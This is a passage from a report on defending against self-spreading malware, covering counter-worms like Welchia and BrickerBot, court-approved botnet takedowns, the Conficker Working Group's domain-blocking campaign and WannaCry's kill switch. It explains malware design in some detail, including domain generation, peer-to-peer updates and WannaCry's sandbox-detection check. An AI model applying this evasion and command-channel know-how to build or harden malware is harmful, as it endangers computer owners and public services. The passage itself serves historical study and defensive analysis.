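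Microsoft owned the address and barely needed it, so giving it up did little harm and protected the site from every infected machine at once. Help Net Security's *Worm Attack Succeeds and Fails at the Same Time* described this as a surrender, since Microsoft had acted under threat. Giving up the address did not remove the infections, some of which lasted for years.

### Welchia

Welchia, also called Nachi, began spreading a week after Blaster. It entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster's program file, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It then used each one to look for others. Its author, whom nobody has publicly identified, programmed it to delete itself on 1 January 2004.

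Welchia looked for machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether there is a computer at an address. DePaul Information Services, which ran a university network in Chicago, told users that a machine with Blaster might try one address a second, and a machine with Welchia up to 300. The university cut off machines infected with either worm.

The best-documented damage was at the US Navy. Welchia reached the Navy Marine Corps Intranet at 3:05 p.m. on Monday 18 August and affected only its unclassified part, according to a Navy statement reported by IT World Canada. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that the worm slowed web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. The Navy had spent weeks testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it. "We were erring on the side of caution," said Captain Chris Christopher, who helped run the network.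 Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reported that Welchia caused the network's first serious shutdown, and quoted Christopher saying it acted as "an unintentional denial-of-service attack".

Blaster had not infected the Navy's network, according to Smarter MSP, a trade blog. The blog also reports that Welchia disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand.

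Welchia's repairs were also unreliable. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia installed the Blaster patch improperly, which could leave a machine vulnerable and cause problems when the owner tried to install the genuine version. Welchia could also get in through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, so installing the Blaster patch did not always keep it out.

Nicholas Weaver, who had helped model Code Red, read that Welchia had made three-quarters of the Navy's network unusable. On the Bugtraq mailing list, Weaver (2003) called the report "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. A new version of Welchia appeared early the next year. DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* listed four flaws that it could use, twice as many as the original could, and noted that it also removed files left by MyDoom, an email worm.

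### Hajime and BrickerBot

The idea returned in 2016 with Mirai, a botnet of routers, cameras and other household devices. Mirai logged in to devices whose owners had never changed the factory password, then used them to flood its targets with traffic. F5's *BrickerBot* lists Dyn, a company that ran part of the internet's naming system, among Mirai's victims in late 2016. Few owners knew that these devices needed updates, and many manufacturers supplied none.

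Sam Edwards and Ioannis Profetis of Rapidity Networks, a security company, discovered Hajime that October. It got into devices in much the same way as Mirai, then blocked the network ports that Mirai used. It occasionally displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions. *Hajime Malware Infects Tens of Thousands of IoT Devices* (Goldman, 2017) reported that by April 2017 Hajime had infected tens of thousands of devices and was competing with Mirai for more.

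Hajime existed only in a device's memory, so a restart removed it and left the device unprotected against whichever worm arrived first. Nobody has publicly identified its author. The known versions had no attack code, but Radware's *Hajime IoT Botnet* pointed out that the author could quickly add new functions to every infected device. The devices passed updates among themselves over the public BitTorrent file-sharing network, so there was no central server for the authorities to seize.

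BrickerBot was much more destructive. It logged in to the same kinds of device and disabled them permanently. It did not use its victims to reach others, as SiliconANGLE's *Nasty new bot bricks devices in 'permanent denial-of-service' attack* (2017) explained, so it was not strictly a worm. Its author, who called himself Janit0r, said he had not planned to destroy anything. According to Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*, he had written 84 routines to secure devices and erased storage only on those he could not protect.

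Janit0r claimed to have disabled 200,000 devices by January 2017 and more than two million by late April. Silicon UK reported both figures as unverified. When he retired that December, he claimed ten million. He also published a list of outages he had caused at internet service providers and BrickerBot's source code, which other criminals could then use (Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices*). *Deobfuscating BrickerBot* (nyoshimizu, 2018) archived his posts, including one about an incident at Rogers, a Canadian provider.

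### Whether a counter-worm can catch up

Supporters of counter-worms argue that only a self-spreading program can match a worm's speed. People now make a similar argument for using AI agents against other AI agents. For worms, we can test the argument with the growth equation.

Suppose that both worms use the same flaw and spread equally fast, and that the counter-worm can enter every susceptible machine, including those already infected. Let k be the number of machines with the malicious worm for each copy of the counter-worm at the moment of release, when both are still rare. Extending the logistic equation to two worms gives the largest share of susceptible machines that the malicious worm holds at any one time:

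peak share = (√(1 + k) − 1) / (√(1 + k) + 1)

If 75,000 machines are susceptible, as with Slammer, and defenders release one copy of the counter-worm when the malicious worm has reached 750, then k is 750. The malicious worm still peaks at 93% of machines because it has a head start of nine or ten doublings. If the defenders could start from 750 machines at once, k would be 1 and the peak only 17%, but hundreds of owners would have to agree in advance to host the counter-worm.

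They could also make the counter-worm faster. A single copy that spreads at twice the malicious worm's rate holds the peak to 44%. But with random scanning, each machine must try twice as many addresses to spread that fast, which doubles the traffic it sends. The equation leaves out congestion, which Welchia caused on the networks it was supposed to help.

These figures favor the counter-worm because they assume it is ready when the outbreak starts. Welchia came a week after Blaster, too late to prevent the outbreak. A malicious worm can also keep a counter-worm out by closing the flaw it used to get in, much as Hajime blocked the ports Mirai used.

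### Owners who never act

The argument for counter-worms is stronger after an outbreak has peaked, when speed matters less. Many machines stay infected because their owners do not know or do not care, while other people suffer the attacks those machines launch. A counter-worm can reach these machines without anyone having to find their owners.

A worm released to fight other worms acts on a machine whether its owner has neglected it or has a reason to wait. The Navy was still testing the patch because a faulty update could have broken its systems, but Welchia installed it anyway, and did so badly. BrickerBot's targets were better chosen, since nobody was likely to repair most of those devices. But their owners lost equipment without warning, and some internet providers lost service.

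Janit0r described his project as "chemotherapy" and hoped it had given governments and manufacturers another year to fix the problem. They had not fixed it by March 2026, when US, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that had taken over more than three million household devices, according to Krebs on Security (2026). BrickerBot may have reduced attacks for a while, but nobody can say by how much without a reliable count of the devices it disabled.

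Better engineering could solve the traffic problem. The Navy would have avoided most of its trouble if the counter-worm had tried only one address a second, and a slow pace is acceptable for cleaning up old infections. Careful testing would reduce the risk of bad repairs, although no author can test a program on every configuration it will run on.

Control is harder to guarantee. Welchia's expiry date was a sensible precaution, but it relied on each machine's clock, and wrong clocks had kept Code Red active past its own stopping date. Hajime's author could correct mistakes by sending new instructions, but this left tens of thousands of owners dependent on a stranger's goodwill, and anyone who stole that control would have had a working botnet.

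Counter-worms also hinder other responders. The security company Symantec said Welchia was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster (InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*). Administrators had to work out whether a patch on a machine was genuine or Welchia's faulty copy. They also couldn't trust a program just because it was presented as a fix, since at least one virus was posing as a "Blaster Worm Fix", according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Blaster Worm Cleanup* (2003).

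Good intentions are a weak legal defence too, as Morris found on appeal. Anyone who releases a counter-worm intends to enter computers without authorisation.

### Cleaning with a court's permission

Governments have cleaned infected machines remotely without releasing anything that spreads. Police take over the malware's command channel, and when infected machines connect for instructions, they reply with an order to stop or delete the malware. This method needs no scanning, and officials can end the operation by switching off one server.

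The first US operation of this kind was against Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords and had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 the Justice Department filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants, alleging fraud and illegal interception. It seized five command servers and 29 domain names under warrants, and obtained a temporary restraining order that let it respond to infected machines in the United States. The department's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* explains that seizing the servers was not enough, because Coreflood would have kept running and collecting passwords if they had simply stopped responding.

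The substitute server therefore told each machine to temporarily stop running Coreflood, though owners could opt out. The government left Coreflood installed at first. Antivirus programs caught up with it because it could no longer update itself, and internet providers helped the FBI warn victims. The botnet soon shrank by nearly 90% in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*.

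The FBI uninstalled Coreflood only where victims had consented in writing. It sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to machines belonging to 24 victims, none of whom reported any harm (Krebs on Security (2011)). On machines that were still infected, Coreflood would start running again once the FBI switched off its server.

Ten years later, police acted against the Emotet botnet without asking the owner of each infected computer. Emotet spread by email and installed other criminals' malware. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, over 45,000 of them in the United States. In January 2021, police outside the United States replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file that cut infected machines off from the botnet. The machines downloaded it as a routine update. The US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* says the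 file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

On 25 April an uninstall command from the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, took effect on roughly one million remaining machines. The command stopped Emotet from starting but left some of its files behind, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021). Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had exceeded its legal powers.

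PlugX is the closest case to a counter-worm's task, because the version involved was a worm that spread on USB drives. Its operators, whom the US government links to China, had left many copies running. In September 2023 Sekoia, a French security company, took over an abandoned command address for $7 and turned it into a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the traffic infected machines send to their command channel. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted it each day.

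Sekoia found that PlugX would delete itself on command, but left each country to decide whether to send that command to machines on its territory. In the United States, the FBI tested the command and obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks (US Department of Justice, *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*). Operations in ten other countries targeted 5,539 addresses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation*). SecurityWeek noted that the command could not reach offline machines or unplugged USB drives.

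About eleven months passed between Sekoia's takeover and the first US warrant. That delay is tolerable for an old infection but far too long for an outbreak that doubles every hour. Taking over a command channel would also have been useless against Slammer, which had none. The FBI could send commands to Coreflood because its old design did not check who sent them, whereas many newer botnets did check, as Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) pointed out.

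### Operations in 2026

US authorities continued to use court-approved cleaning in 2026, on fairly small numbers of machines. In April the FBI announced Operation Masquerade, which removed Russian military intelligence from hijacked home and office routers. The FBI sent commands that restored the routers' DNS settings and closed the intruders' original way in. It had tested them on the affected models, and owners could undo the changes with the reset button (US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*).

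In November, officials removed Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs a way into computers, from more than 100 servers. This disrupted the network that delivered and controlled the malware. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that Gootloader has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Internet providers and response teams helped notify the owners of other infected systems.

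Officials had taken a more limited approach to Sality, a botnet dating from 2003 whose machines passed commands to each other. An operation announced on 1 September redirected the machines to a sinkhole and seized domain names. It left owners to clean their own machines, with help from internet providers and response teams, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

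Germany has given its police explicit powers to do this kind of work. The Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, approved the law in November after the Bundestag passed it (dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026)). As introduced in June, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026) let federal police redirect malicious traffic and delete or alter malicious data on a computer without the owner's knowledge. Police would need a court order to enter a private system without consent if doing so could expose personal data. In an emergency, senior officers could give the order themselves, but it would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. These powers would remove much of the delay seen with PlugX.

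interface, a think tank, warned of collateral damage and of the police's tools spreading to others. The bill required police to secure their tools against misuse and to reverse their changes afterwards where possible, but it also allowed operations that unavoidably affected third parties.

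## Conficker from 2008: a volunteer coalition against a changing worm

Conficker's author designed the Windows worm, which appeared in November 2008, so that infected machines accepted new code only if it carried a digital signature that no one else could produce. Police therefore could not clean up those machines remotely, as they could with Coreflood and PlugX, whose infected machines obeyed whoever controlled the command channel. Anyone else who took over Conficker's channel could see which machines were calling in but could not tell them to stop. Defenders could only keep the author from reaching the machines, and they had to succeed every day for as long as the machines stayed infected.

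Volunteers from security companies, universities and the organisations that run the internet's naming system took on that job. The fullest account of their work is *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned from The Rendon Group, a consulting firm.

### Versions A and B

Microsoft released an emergency patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, because attackers already had working code for it. Version A of Conficker appeared on 21 November. SRI International, which monitored a block of internet addresses for attacks, had been seeing about 3,000 infected computers an hour. Fifteen hours after the number began to rise, it was seeing 115,000 an hour. The total doubled roughly every three hours, and Conficker infections doubled somewhat faster, since older malware accounted for most of the original 3,000.

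Code Red had spread several times as fast, but Conficker had far more machines to infect. The security company Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker also used little bandwidth and gave owners few signs of infection, which made it much closer than Slammer to the quiet worm that Moore and colleagues had worried about in 2003. By late December 2008, SRI estimated that version A had infected between 1 million and 1.5 million computers.

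Version B appeared on 29 December. It could also spread through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords, so it got into computers that version A could not reach. An infected drive could reinfect a machine that its owner had just cleaned. Version B also switched off many antivirus programs. Infections in the British, French and German armed forces became public.

Version A relied on a file from a public website to work out which country an address was in. Researchers cut off access to that file, so version B carried its own copy.

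### Domain generation and sinkholes

Infected machines need a way to find their instructions. Earlier botnets usually had a fixed list of a few dozen domain names, which defenders could find in the program and block. Conficker instead calculated a new list of names every day, a technique called domain generation.

*Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) describes how this worked. Each infected machine got the date from a major website such as Google or Yahoo and used it as the starting value for a calculation. The results looked random, but every machine with the same version of the worm got the same 250 domain names and tried to contact each one. The worm's author could run the calculation in advance, register one of the 250 names, and leave an update there for every machine to collect. Blocking the source of the date was impractical because the sites were among the most popular on the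 internet.

The method's weakness is that anyone with a copy of the worm can do the same calculation. Researchers soon did so for versions A and B, and began registering the names before the worm's author could. They pointed the names at sinkholes, so infected machines trying to fetch instructions connected to the researchers' servers instead, which logged the machines' addresses.

Researchers used these logs to estimate the botnet's size, and some internet providers used them to identify infected customers. But the number of addresses could differ from the number of infected computers, because an office full of computers may share one address and a home computer may use several in a week. The Rendon Group estimated that between 5 million and 13 million computers had version A or B a year after the outbreak, based on about 6 million addresses.

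### The failure against Srizbi

Defenders had tried the same method that autumn against another botnet, Srizbi, and had run out of money. Srizbi was one of the world's largest sources of spam, and its command servers were at a hosting company called McColo. In November 2008, internet providers stopped carrying McColo's traffic. Antivirus companies reported that spam fell by 60–75% for a time, according to *Conficker Summary and Review*, a slide presentation Piscitello prepared for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system.

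When Srizbi's machines could not reach their usual servers, they generated domain names and tried those. The security company FireEye worked out the names and registered them first, in coordination with Microsoft and Verisign, the company that runs .com. This kept Srizbi's owners out for about two weeks. FireEye could not afford to keep buying names indefinitely, and the owners regained control once it stopped.

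Conficker was heading the same way in January 2009. Support Intelligence, a small security company, was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense, 250 for each of the worm's two versions. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, an extract from a Microsoft security report, put the cost of doing this commercially at thousands of dollars a day. Symantec, Kaspersky and others contributed money, but Rick Wesson still did much of the work. In a comment on the article, the security researcher Gadi Evron credited him with starting the effort.

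### How the Working Group formed

Every domain name ends in a top-level domain, such as .com or .cn, and one organisation, called a registry, keeps the list of names under each one. A registry can set a name aside without selling it, so if the registries cooperated, defenders would no longer have to buy names one at a time.

Versions A and B used only eight top-level domains between them, and three companies, Verisign, Afilias and Neustar, managed the five that both versions used. In late January, T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar for help with names ending in .biz. Joffe then asked ICANN to waive its usual registration fees. ICANN agreed, although it had never received such a request before.

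On 28 January the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets, set up a mailing list that began with nine people. Many of them met the following week in Atlanta, at a conference on the domain name system that ICANN had already planned. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a longer report with the same title as the slides, describes how they divided the work. Researchers would calculate each day's domain names and send them to the registries, the registries would block them, and ICANN would handle the contracts and approach the registries that ran national domains.

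China's registry mattered because version B used .cn domains. The coalition's members had expected trouble, but the Chinese authorities agreed as soon as a public holiday ended. Some analysts said the authorities also took over domain names that other people already owned, without first checking who the owners were. China kept the resulting data on its own sinkhole, and sharing it with the American members caused friction.

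Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the worm author's arrest and conviction. By then the members had secured every domain name that Conficker would generate over the next ten days. They became known as the Conficker Working Group.

### The author's reply

Within about a week, researchers found a modified form of version B that could receive updates without contacting a domain name. Version C, a much larger rewrite, followed around the beginning of March. SRI and most of the Working Group called it C, while Microsoft called it Conficker.D.

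Version C would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April, across more than 100 top-level domains, most of which belonged to individual countries. Symantec described the increase as a direct response to the Working Group. Version C also stopped its victims from visiting the websites of Microsoft and antivirus companies, and deleted the restore points that Windows keeps for undoing recent changes.

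The more important change was that infected machines could now find and update each other directly. When two of them connected, they compared version numbers, and the machine with the newer code passed it to the other. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran analyzed this part of the program at SRI in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009). They found that it freed the machines from depending on domain names, and that defenders had "no equivalent capability" to interfere with it. This code also needed the worm author's signature, so defenders could not use the direct links to send a cleaning tool.

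Some members suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy to keep defenders busy. But the worm's author first had to get version C onto machines running version B, which still relied on the original 250 names.

The first upgrades came on 5 March. The Working Group then failed to register two names, for 10 and 17 March, and many more machines upgraded. The Rendon Group reports two missed names in one passage and three in another, and blames mainly human error, including mistakes in preparing the lists. In total, nearly a million machines moved to version C. Although most machines had not upgraded, one member wrote on 19 March, "We've lost the battle." As late as September, SRI knew of no version A machine that had upgraded.

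### What one missed name was worth

A version B machine tried all 250 names on its list, so the worm's author could reach every machine with that version through a single missed name. According to Leder and Werner, each version C machine instead picked 500 of the 50,000 names at random and tried them once a day. Each machine therefore had a 1% chance of trying any given name. If a million machines had version C, the author could reach about 10,000 of them that day through one missed name.

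The share grows quickly with the number of names. If the author controls k names on the same day, then:

share of machines reached = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

| Names the author controls that day | Names blocked | Machines reached, out of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 96,000 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 395,000 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 634,000 |
| 230 | 99.54% | 901,000 |

If defenders blocked 99.9% of the domain names, the worm's author could still reach almost two-fifths of the infected machines in a day. Missing just one name a day would let the author reach half the machines in 69 days.

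These figures are slightly too high, because many home computers would have been switched off before they had tried all 500 names. Each machine waited 40 to 50 seconds between attempts, so working through the list took more than six hours.

A single mistake by the defenders did about 100 times less harm with version C than with version B, but they had 200 times as many names to get right each day. Version C also raised the cost of defence far more than the cost of attack. At the prices Support Intelligence had faced, 50,000 names would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, while the worm's author needed to pay for only a few. The defence would have been unaffordable if the registries had not blocked names for free.

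Version C's domain names were also shorter, at four to nine letters, so 150 to 200 a day matched existing websites. About 1% of the infected machines could be expected to visit each of those sites, and the Working Group had to check whether its owner was legitimate. The longer names of the earlier versions matched existing sites less often, but when they did, every infected machine tried to visit the site. Southwest Airlines learned in early March that one of its addresses was on the list for the 13th, when millions of computers might try to reach it. The airline redirected the address to a sinkhole in time.

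### Three weeks to reach more than 100 countries

SRI published its analysis of version C on 8 March, which left just over three weeks until 1 April. ICANN had never tried to contact every national registry in an emergency, and some of its contact details were out of date or led to people with no authority to act. Its staff sent each registry a list of names to block and a briefing on the threat. Companies that ran the technical side of several national domains helped reach others. Afilias, for example, handled about a dozen, including those of India and Honduras.

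Not every registry was willing to cooperate. Some wanted to check their national law first, and a few concluded that it did not allow what the Working Group was asking. One accused ICANN of threatening it. According to Piscitello, some registries refused to block names without a court order. Because there was a new list every day, even a one-day wait for an order could leave names unblocked.

Sources disagree about how complete the blocking was. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) says that ICANN had secured the cooperation of all 110 registries by 1 April. The Rendon Group says only that the "vast majority" cooperated, although it also reports that the Working Group blocked every name that day. The Rendon Group and Piscitello both describe refusals, so the blocking probably had some gaps.

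In mid-March the Working Group split into subgroups for tasks such as analysing the code, registering names and running the sinkholes. About a dozen people formed a core group that made the main decisions by consensus. The full mailing list was too large for making decisions, with at least 300 people on it by late March, and some members worried that Conficker's author was one of them. Many members had other full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and at weekends.

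The Working Group had told reporters that 1 April was only the first day of the new list. Newspapers and television still treated it as the day Conficker would strike, but nothing unusual happened.

### Version E

A week later, the author sent version E over the direct links between version C machines, which did not depend on the blocked domain names. Version E installed Waledac, a program for sending spam, and fake antivirus software designed to frighten people into paying for it. On 3 May, version E deleted itself and left version C in place.

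Another criminal group had written Waledac, and the fixed end date suggests that Conficker's author had rented out the machines for a month. The Rendon Group knew of no later update to any version. Ten years later, Bekker (2019), in *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned*, still described this "low-yield scareware campaign" as the botnet's only use.

### What the members thought of their work

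The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. All but one considered the group a success or a qualified success at slowing the worm and preventing a major attack. They saw its main achievement as denying the author control of the botnet. They were judging their own work, and core members also reviewed the draft report and helped write its recommendations. Even so, the members were frank about what had gone wrong.

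People interviewed about the Conficker Working Group judged the cleanup of infected machines to be its biggest failure, and one called it an "absolute failure". In February, some members had believed that they only needed to hold off the worm's author until owners installed the patch. Many owners never did, and the cleanup lasted for years. The group did not set up a cleanup subgroup until after 1 April, and its contacts with internet providers depended on personal connections. Some interviewees thought the cleanup should have started earlier, while another thought it was impossible and the group should never have attempted it.

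Most of the recommendations responded to specific problems. Volunteers had missed the names in March partly because nobody had time to check the lists twice, so the review proposed hiring two or three staff to handle daily tasks and keep records. Some interviewees doubted that this would have prevented every error. Members also wished they had prepared for a long campaign from the start. Registries kept asking when they could stop, and some later gave up blocking version C's names.

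The coalition's first members could work quickly because they already knew and trusted each other, but relying on those ties also kept useful people out. SRI published its widely read analysis of Conficker A and B on 4 February, before anyone from SRI belonged to the group. One interviewee said that at some point "you have to give information to those you don't trust". The review recommended a core small enough for members to trust each other, with a wider circle for everyone the worm affected.

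Sinkhole data raised questions of ownership and privacy. A list of infected computers is valuable to companies that sell cleaning services and to criminals looking for easy targets. The Working Group had moved its data to Georgia Tech because competing companies regarded it as neutral. The review endorsed the move and recommended that future groups agree at the start on who may use the data and who gets credit. Several researchers thought the Working Group had made too little use of the data it collected.

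The coalition's relations with the US government were poor. US-CERT, the government's response team, had nobody on the coalition's mailing list until mid-March 2009. Members complained that officials took information without giving any back, and that classified briefings repeated their research word for word without naming them. In May, President Obama criticised the "disorganized response to Conficker", which members took as a reference to federal agencies. The review called for an official channel for early warnings and for information to flow both ways, but did not propose that the government take charge. Several interviewees thought American leadership would have made it harder to win cooperation abroad, a problem that would also arise with a spreading AI agent.

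None of the interviewees recommended a permanent organisation to handle every threat, because they thought each one was different. They disagreed about whether the same people could have coped with a second worm like Conficker. One said they would have found a way, and another said there was "no chance". A third believed the problem had already arisen, and that Zeus, malware that stole banking details, had grown so large because everyone was working on Conficker.

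### Whether the author was really trying

Conficker's author never launched the attack that many experts feared. The Working Group may have prevented it, or the author may never have meant to carry it out. The Rendon Group leaned towards giving the Working Group some credit, but added that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest".

Events in the first months support that doubt. Version A began checking for instructions on 26 November, about ten weeks before the registries started blocking names. Researchers were registering some names in that period, but the worm's author needed only one name they had missed to reach each version. The author therefore had plenty of chances to use the botnet before the Working Group existed, yet Leder and Werner report that nobody saw an infected machine download anything from a generated name until the middle of March.

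Defenders could not block the direct links in version C, so the worm's author still had up to a million machines available for any purpose. Blocking domain names therefore cannot explain why those machines sent spam for a month and then went quiet. Some members of the Working Group thought the publicity had frightened the author off. If so, the group may deserve part of the credit, but so do the television reports that its members found unhelpful.

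On the other hand, the author clearly wanted to keep control. Within weeks of the Working Group's announcement, the author wrote two new versions, each designed to get round the group's main defence, and in March took advantage of the missed names. That reached fewer than a million machines, while several million others stayed on versions A and B, cut off from new orders.

The evidence therefore shows, at most, that the Working Group kept most of the botnet out of the worm's author's control from February 2009, so a later attack would have had to rely on a much smaller part of it. That part was still large enough to do serious damage, although it shrank by about two-thirds in eight months, from over a million addresses used by version C machines in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December.

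The defence also depended on the worm's author not trying very hard to defeat it. Interviewees told the Rendon Group that a determined author would have found a gap in the registrations and used it. Piscitello concluded that blocking domain names at the registries "does not scale", because an author can add names and countries more easily than defenders can recruit the registries to block them.

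## WannaCry in 2017: a kill switch found by accident

WannaCry spread around the world on Friday 12 May 2017 and largely stopped when a British researcher registered a domain name. He was trying to count the infected machines and did not learn for several hours that he had stopped the worm. The people fighting Conficker had to block up to 50,000 domain names a day to keep that worm's author from sending it new orders.

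WannaCry was ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Ransomware at the time usually arrived through phishing emails or existing botnets, but WannaCry spread between Windows computers by itself. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

### A leaked exploit

The worm relied on EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed. EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network, letting an intruder run programs on another machine without anyone clicking anything. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), the NSA reportedly spent nearly a year developing the exploit and then used it in secret for at least five years.

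Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit online. WannaCry appeared about a month later, so owners had almost two months to install the patch.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines in seven hours and doubled every 1.2 hours. These figures do not fit together well, because growing from one machine to 230,000 in that time takes nearly 18 doublings, or one every 24 minutes. Either the worm started on about 4,000 machines at once, or it spread much faster at first. Even a doubling every 24 minutes is close to Code Red's rate.

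### England's health service

The National Health Service (NHS) was among the best-known victims, although it was not a specific target. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry had locked staff out of devices at 595 family doctors' practices and at 34 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other local services.

Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, and others depended on records held by an infected trust. Staff went back to pen and paper. The worm infected only 1% of the NHS's diagnostic equipment, but hospitals also disconnected scanners and laboratory machines to protect them, so doctors had to wait for results.

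NHS England, which led the response, identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but nobody counted the diverted patients or the appointments that family doctors cancelled.

The health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. Trusts did not know whom to tell, so some called the police and others one of two national health bodies. As in 1988, organisations that had cut off their email to stay safe missed advice sent that way. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones, and the National Audit Office heard that this had worked well.

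The day of the week helped because most family doctors' practices close at weekends, which gave staff two days to repair and patch their computers before patients returned on Monday.

### Registering the name

When WannaCry first ran on a new machine, it tried to contact a website with a long, meaningless domain name. If the website answered, the program quit. If not, it installed itself, encrypted files and looked for more machines to infect. It repeated the check whenever the machine restarted. At first nobody had registered the domain name, so every copy installed itself and continued the attack.

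Marcus Hutchins, then 22, tracked botnets for the security company Kryptos Logic from his parents' house in Devon. He was on holiday that week. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, which he wrote the next day as MalwareTech (2017), describes how he came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. and found a threat-sharing service full of reports from the NHS. He got a copy of the worm from another researcher, ran it on a test system, saw it look up an unregistered domain name, and promptly registered that name.

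This was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand such names in the past year. They usually belonged to a botnet's command channel. He would point each one at a sinkhole, as Conficker's defenders had done, and then study the malware for a way to interfere with it. TechCentral quotes him as saying that 5,000 or 6,000 machines connected as soon as he registered WannaCry's name, and 200,000 within an hour.

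| British time, 12 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 a.m. | Infected machines begin looking up the name |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts report problems |
| 1:06 p.m. | NHS England's emergency team hears of the attack |
| About 3 p.m. | Hutchins registers the name |
| 4 p.m. | NHS England declares a major incident |
| About 6:30 p.m. | Hutchins and his colleagues try to work out what the name does |
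| 6:45 p.m. | NHS England takes charge of the health service's response |

The time of registration comes from *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017), a statement to the US Congress by Kryptos Logic's chief executive. The worm had largely stopped an hour before the NHS declared an emergency. The National Audit Office says the researcher activated the kill switch in the evening, but that was when people found out what he had done.

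The first sign was that an analyst at another company could not get Hutchins's copy of the worm to run. Hutchins asked a colleague to check whether WannaCry would move on to other domain names, as Conficker did. The colleague reported that registering the name seemed to have set off the encryption. TechCrunch reports that for a few minutes the researchers did not know whether to keep the name active. If they had given it up, the worm would have started spreading again.

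Meanwhile Darien Huss, of the security company Proofpoint, had posted the opposite conclusion on Twitter. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm on a test system. It did nothing while it could reach the website, and encrypted the files once he blocked the connection. His colleague Jamie Hankins later said that they had been under so much stress that they needed 45 minutes to understand a simple piece of code.

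Neino told Congress that the team had recognised what looked like an "anti-detection mechanism" before registering the name. Hutchins's account is more convincing because he wrote it within a day and it explains why the researchers were still confused more than three hours later.

### Why the worm checked for a website

Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) describes two theories for why the kill switch existed. One is that the worm's creators wanted a way to stop it if it spread further than they intended. They could have done so by registering one domain name, without running a command channel. But this would have been a poor way to keep control of the worm, because anyone who examined it could use the kill switch too.

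Hutchins thought the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request themselves. On the real internet, a request to an unregistered name should fail, so malware can treat an answer as a sign of a sandbox and quit. Malware called Necurs did this more carefully, looking up five random names and quitting only if all five led to the same address. WannaCry always used the same name, so registering it made the real internet look like a sandbox to every copy.

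WannaCry may also have been unfinished. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Jack Rhysider, Hutchins pointed to a fault in how it collected ransoms. Ransomware usually gives each victim a separate Bitcoin address so the criminals can see who has paid. WannaCry used only about three addresses for everyone, which made it "essentially a file shredder". If the worm escaped early, that would explain why it still contained such a crude check, but not what the check was for. Only WannaCry's creators know what they intended, but the sandbox theory has the best support because other malware used the same trick.

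### Keeping the switch on

The kill switch could not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Hutchins told IBTimes UK that he knew of no way to recover them except paying the ransom, which might not work. Researchers later managed to decrypt files in limited cases.

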